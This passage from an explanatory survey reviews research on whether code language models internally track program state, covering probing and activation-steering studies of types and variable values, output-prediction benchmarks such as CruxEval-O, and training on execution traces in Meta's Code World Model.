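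Wu, Geiger and Millière also tried a linear probe, like the ones used on Karel, to predict the value of every variable after each line. It got the complete state right at most 8.9% of the time. One state in 16 comes after the first line, when only one variable has a value, so a probe that got only those states right would score 6%. Despite the low score, the patches show that the model does track values. It carries the values the question needs but keeps no full record of the state in one place.

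### Types in pretrained code models

A variable's type is the kind of value it holds, such as an integer, a string or a list. It is a simplified description of the program's state, like the sign of a number in abstract interpretation. In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) looked for information about types inside two models pretrained on real code, CodeLlama-7B and SantaCoder-1.1B.

Their test programs, which a generator wrote, define two functions and then call one of them with its name left blank. Only one function accepts the argument. Linear probes read the hidden state at the blank and predicted the argument's type, the type of the result and which function fits. The table gives the probes' selectivity (accuracy above a random-label control) for Python with and without type annotations:

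| Prediction | Perfect score | CodeLlama, annotated | CodeLlama, unannotated | SantaCoder, annotated | SantaCoder, unannotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument's type | 87.5 | 86 | 84 | 86 | 85 |
| Result's type | 87.5 | 83 | 44 | 79 | 40 |
| Which function fits | 50 | 47 | 12 | 43 | 4 |

The argument's type is easy to see because a line such as `n = 30328` comes just before the call. Without annotations, the other two rows require inferring what a function accepts from its body. A probe that could recover both functions' return types, but not which function fits, would score about 37.5 on the second row, so 44 and 40 are only slightly better. The models clearly encode types that are visible in the code, but the evidence that they infer hidden types is much weaker.

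The type encoding carries over between languages. Probes trained on unannotated Python scored 47 (CodeLlama) and 73 (SantaCoder) on argument types in Java. Misleading variable names, such as a string called `var_int`, lowered the scores on unannotated Python from 84 to 61 for CodeLlama and from 85 to 76 for SantaCoder. Gorgone and Carcassi did not run interventions to test whether the models use these types.

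In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) intervened on model activations, using real code from GitHub. They took type annotations that the StarCoderBase models predicted correctly, then renamed variables and types or deleted other annotations until the prediction was wrong. In one program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the model's prediction from `dict` to `Repository`, although the program still did the same thing.

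They then averaged the difference between the model's hidden states on the original and edited programs:

t = average of [h(original) − h(edited)]

Adding the vector t to the hidden states for new programs corrected many errors. When the edits had renamed types, the 1-billion-parameter model recovered the right answer in 90% of Python cases and 75% of TypeScript cases. A vector computed from one language also corrected errors in the other.

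Because t is an average over many different types, it cannot specify that a particular variable is a `dict`, so the model must have got that information from the program. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the edits had obscured the task, and that t directs the model back to predicting a type. But the 90% comes from programs that kept their original variable names, so the model may still have predicted types from names such as `config`.

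### Values, loops and function calls

Names and comments can also mislead models about a program's output. For *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 short Python functions and made versions in which a name or comment contradicted the code, for example by changing "even" to "odd". All four models they tested often gave the output the words suggested. Patching showed that hidden states at the changed word, and later at a few other tokens, helped determine the answer. The team kept only functions on which at least one model faced such a conflict, so the error rates don't apply to code in general.

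Another difficulty is that a variable's value often appears somewhere in the prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, ran solutions to standard Python exercises and recorded the final value of a variable. They then tested whether a probe could find the right value in cases where a code model had given the wrong one. Across four models, the probe was roughly three times as accurate as guessing among all possible values, but only 0.9 to 1.2 times as accurate as guessing among the values visible in the prompt, which would be right about 31% of the time.

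When the researchers used programs designed for the purpose, the same method did find values that were not in the prompt. The failure on ordinary exercises therefore mainly shows that the test cannot distinguish a value the model computed from one it copied.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, ran a larger study, with 24,300 short Python programs that include loops, branches and nested function calls. Every answer is a single digit, which the model must give at once. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and they tested 15 others. One program starts with a = 3 and b = 4 and repeats this line four times:

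`a, b = b, a + 1`

The pair (a, b) goes from (3, 4) to (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6), so the final value of a is 5.

At each layer, they compared two ways of reading the answer from the last hidden state. The first was a linear probe. For the second, they copied the hidden state into a run on a prompt that contained the question but not the code, then let the model's remaining layers produce the answer. In the main model, which has 28 layers, the second method first worked an average of 10.7 layers after the probe did. The gaps were similar in the other models.

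The gap suggests that an answer can be decodable well before the model can use it. The exact size of the gap is less informative, because removing the code puts the later layers in an unusual situation. A probe that predicts one of ten digits at every layer will also be correct by chance at some early layer, but the main findings held when the team required the probe to be correct at two or three layers in a row.

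Nested calls were especially hard. As call depth rose from one to three, the share of programs on which the main model formed a usable answer and then gave it fell from 61.1% to 2.5%.

The main model did better on loops than on the same steps written out line by line. To find out why, Chen and colleagues copied parts of the late layers from a run on the loop into a run on the matching line-by-line program. They measured how much of the difference in the correct answer's score this removed:

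| What they copied | Difference removed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward output from the matching loop | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| Feed-forward output from a random program | 29.5% | 0 |
| Attention output from the matching loop | 10.9% | 0 |

The late feed-forward steps therefore help produce the answer. But the matching loop has the same answer as the program that received its output, so the copied output may have contained little more than "5". A better control would be an unrelated program whose answer is also 5.

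These probes and edits also target only the final answer, not whether the model passed through (4, 5) to reach it, so they do not answer the main Karel question for programs with loops. Researchers could test this by editing the model's representation of b after the second repetition and checking whether the answer changes to match what the program would output with the new value.

### Predicting what a program outputs

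CruxEval-O tests whether a model can predict the output of a short Python function for a given input. Chen and colleagues tested models on 200 of its 800 items, having them answer without working through the code. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got 50.5% right, and Qwen3-14B, the best model they tried, got 55.0%. These are small models, so the scores do not show what the strongest systems of 2026 can do.

A model's score can depend as much on following the answer format as on understanding the code. The smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model scored 1.0%, largely because it copied the question marks that stood for the answer. A version of the same model trained to follow instructions scored 27.0%.

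A correct output is also weak evidence that a model tracked the program's intermediate states, since the model may recognise that a function sorts a list without following the sort. *CoRE* (2026) therefore adds about four questions per program on intermediate values and decisions, such as what a variable holds when a loop ends, and checks the answers against a recorded run.

### Training on execution traces

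Developers can put a program's intermediate states in the training text instead of leaving the model to infer them. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) did this in *CWM* with Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters. A trace begins with the source code, then alternates between the values of the local variables and the next line to run. If x is 3 before the line `y = x + 1` runs, the trace would give x = 3, then the line, then y = 4 with a mark showing that x has not changed.

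To train Code World Model, the team traced more than 120 million Python functions, as well as tests from real software projects, and used another model to rewrite many of the traces in ordinary English. Training began with 8 trillion tokens of general text and code. Traces and recordings of AI agents working on software made up 30% of the next 5 trillion tokens.

Unlike the Karel model, Code World Model is trained to predict intermediate states. Finding those states encoded in its hidden states would therefore not show an emergent world model by the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

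To measure what the traces contribute, the team trained 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software:

| Training data | CruxEval-O | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| With GitHub pull requests | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| With execution traces as well | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| With agent recordings as well | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Training on traces raised output prediction by 29 points but had no effect on bug fixing. Training on recordings of agents at work had nearly the opposite effect. At least at this size, a model can get much better at predicting what code does without getting better at repairing it.

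### Where Code World Model fails

In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) had Code World Model write a full trace before each answer. The model scored 85.0% at predicting outputs on CruxEval-O and 91.4% on HumanEval, another set of Python problems. Nearly half of the failures on HumanEval, but few on CruxEval-O, happened because the trace was too long to finish.

Most of the other failures involved strings. They made up 46% of the outputs on CruxEval-O but 73% of the wrong answers. In a controlled test, the model had to apply several functions one inside another. With numbers, lists and other non-string data, it was right on all 70 programs with five nested functions. With strings, it did much worse, even though it was right 95.3% of the time on the individual functions. The last column shows what to expect if each function had that accuracy independently:

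| Nested string functions | Accuracy | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% |

Something about nesting therefore makes each step harder. Rahmani attributes this to the way the model divides text into tokens. The characters `-.` form one token on their own but are grouped differently in `a-.-.b`, so the model cannot find them there simply by matching tokens. Such mismatches are probably more common in the odd strings that nested functions produce. The explanation fits the errors, but an experiment with a model that reads one character at a time would test it better.

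Long programs caused a different problem. Rahmani used programs that rearrange the values of five variables up to 128 times. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, usually because the model wrote a line that was not the next one in the program, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct lines and the model only had to fill in the values, it was still right 90% of the time after 128 steps, or about one mistake in 1,200 steps if errors are independent.

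The model was therefore very good at applying a line but bad at keeping track of its place in the program. However, it wrote down all five values after every line, so at each step it only had to read and rearrange the latest values, rather than remember them over 128 steps.

### Inferred, shown and written-out states

A model can arrive at the right state of a program in three ways:

- **Inferred:** The model works out states that its training text never contained. The model that followed chains of variables did this, and the Karel probes suggest that Jin and Rinard's model did too.
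- **Shown:** The model learns to predict states from traces that contain them, as Code World Model did.
- **Written out:** The model writes each state down as it works and reads it back for the next step.

A single model can fit more than one of these categories. Code World Model, for example, was trained on execution traces and also generates them. Models pretrained on ordinary code are hard to classify, because their training data includes tutorials, tests and debugging logs that show some intermediate values.

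States written out in the text can also determine a model's answer on their own. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B had to report whether a file was locked. The researchers rewrote every statement about the lock in the text. On a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is always wrong, the model's score against the true state fell from 0.93 to 0.17 for one file and from 0.88 to 0.24 for another. The model followed the text and had no separate record of the lock's state strong enough to override it.

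Success at coding is mainly evidence that a model can use program states that are written out. A coding agent can reason in text, run the program, read the error message and try again, so it may never need a state that isn't in the text. Its success is weak evidence that the model learned states from traces, since adding traces didn't change Meta's bug-fixing scores. It is even weaker evidence that the model inferred states it was never shown, because its training data may have included them.

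Success at writing programs is stronger evidence that a model has learned what instructions do if the model cannot write notes or run code. The Karel model had to write its programs directly, so its success shows that it had learned something about what the instructions do. But a model could choose the right instructions without tracking the robot's state after each one.
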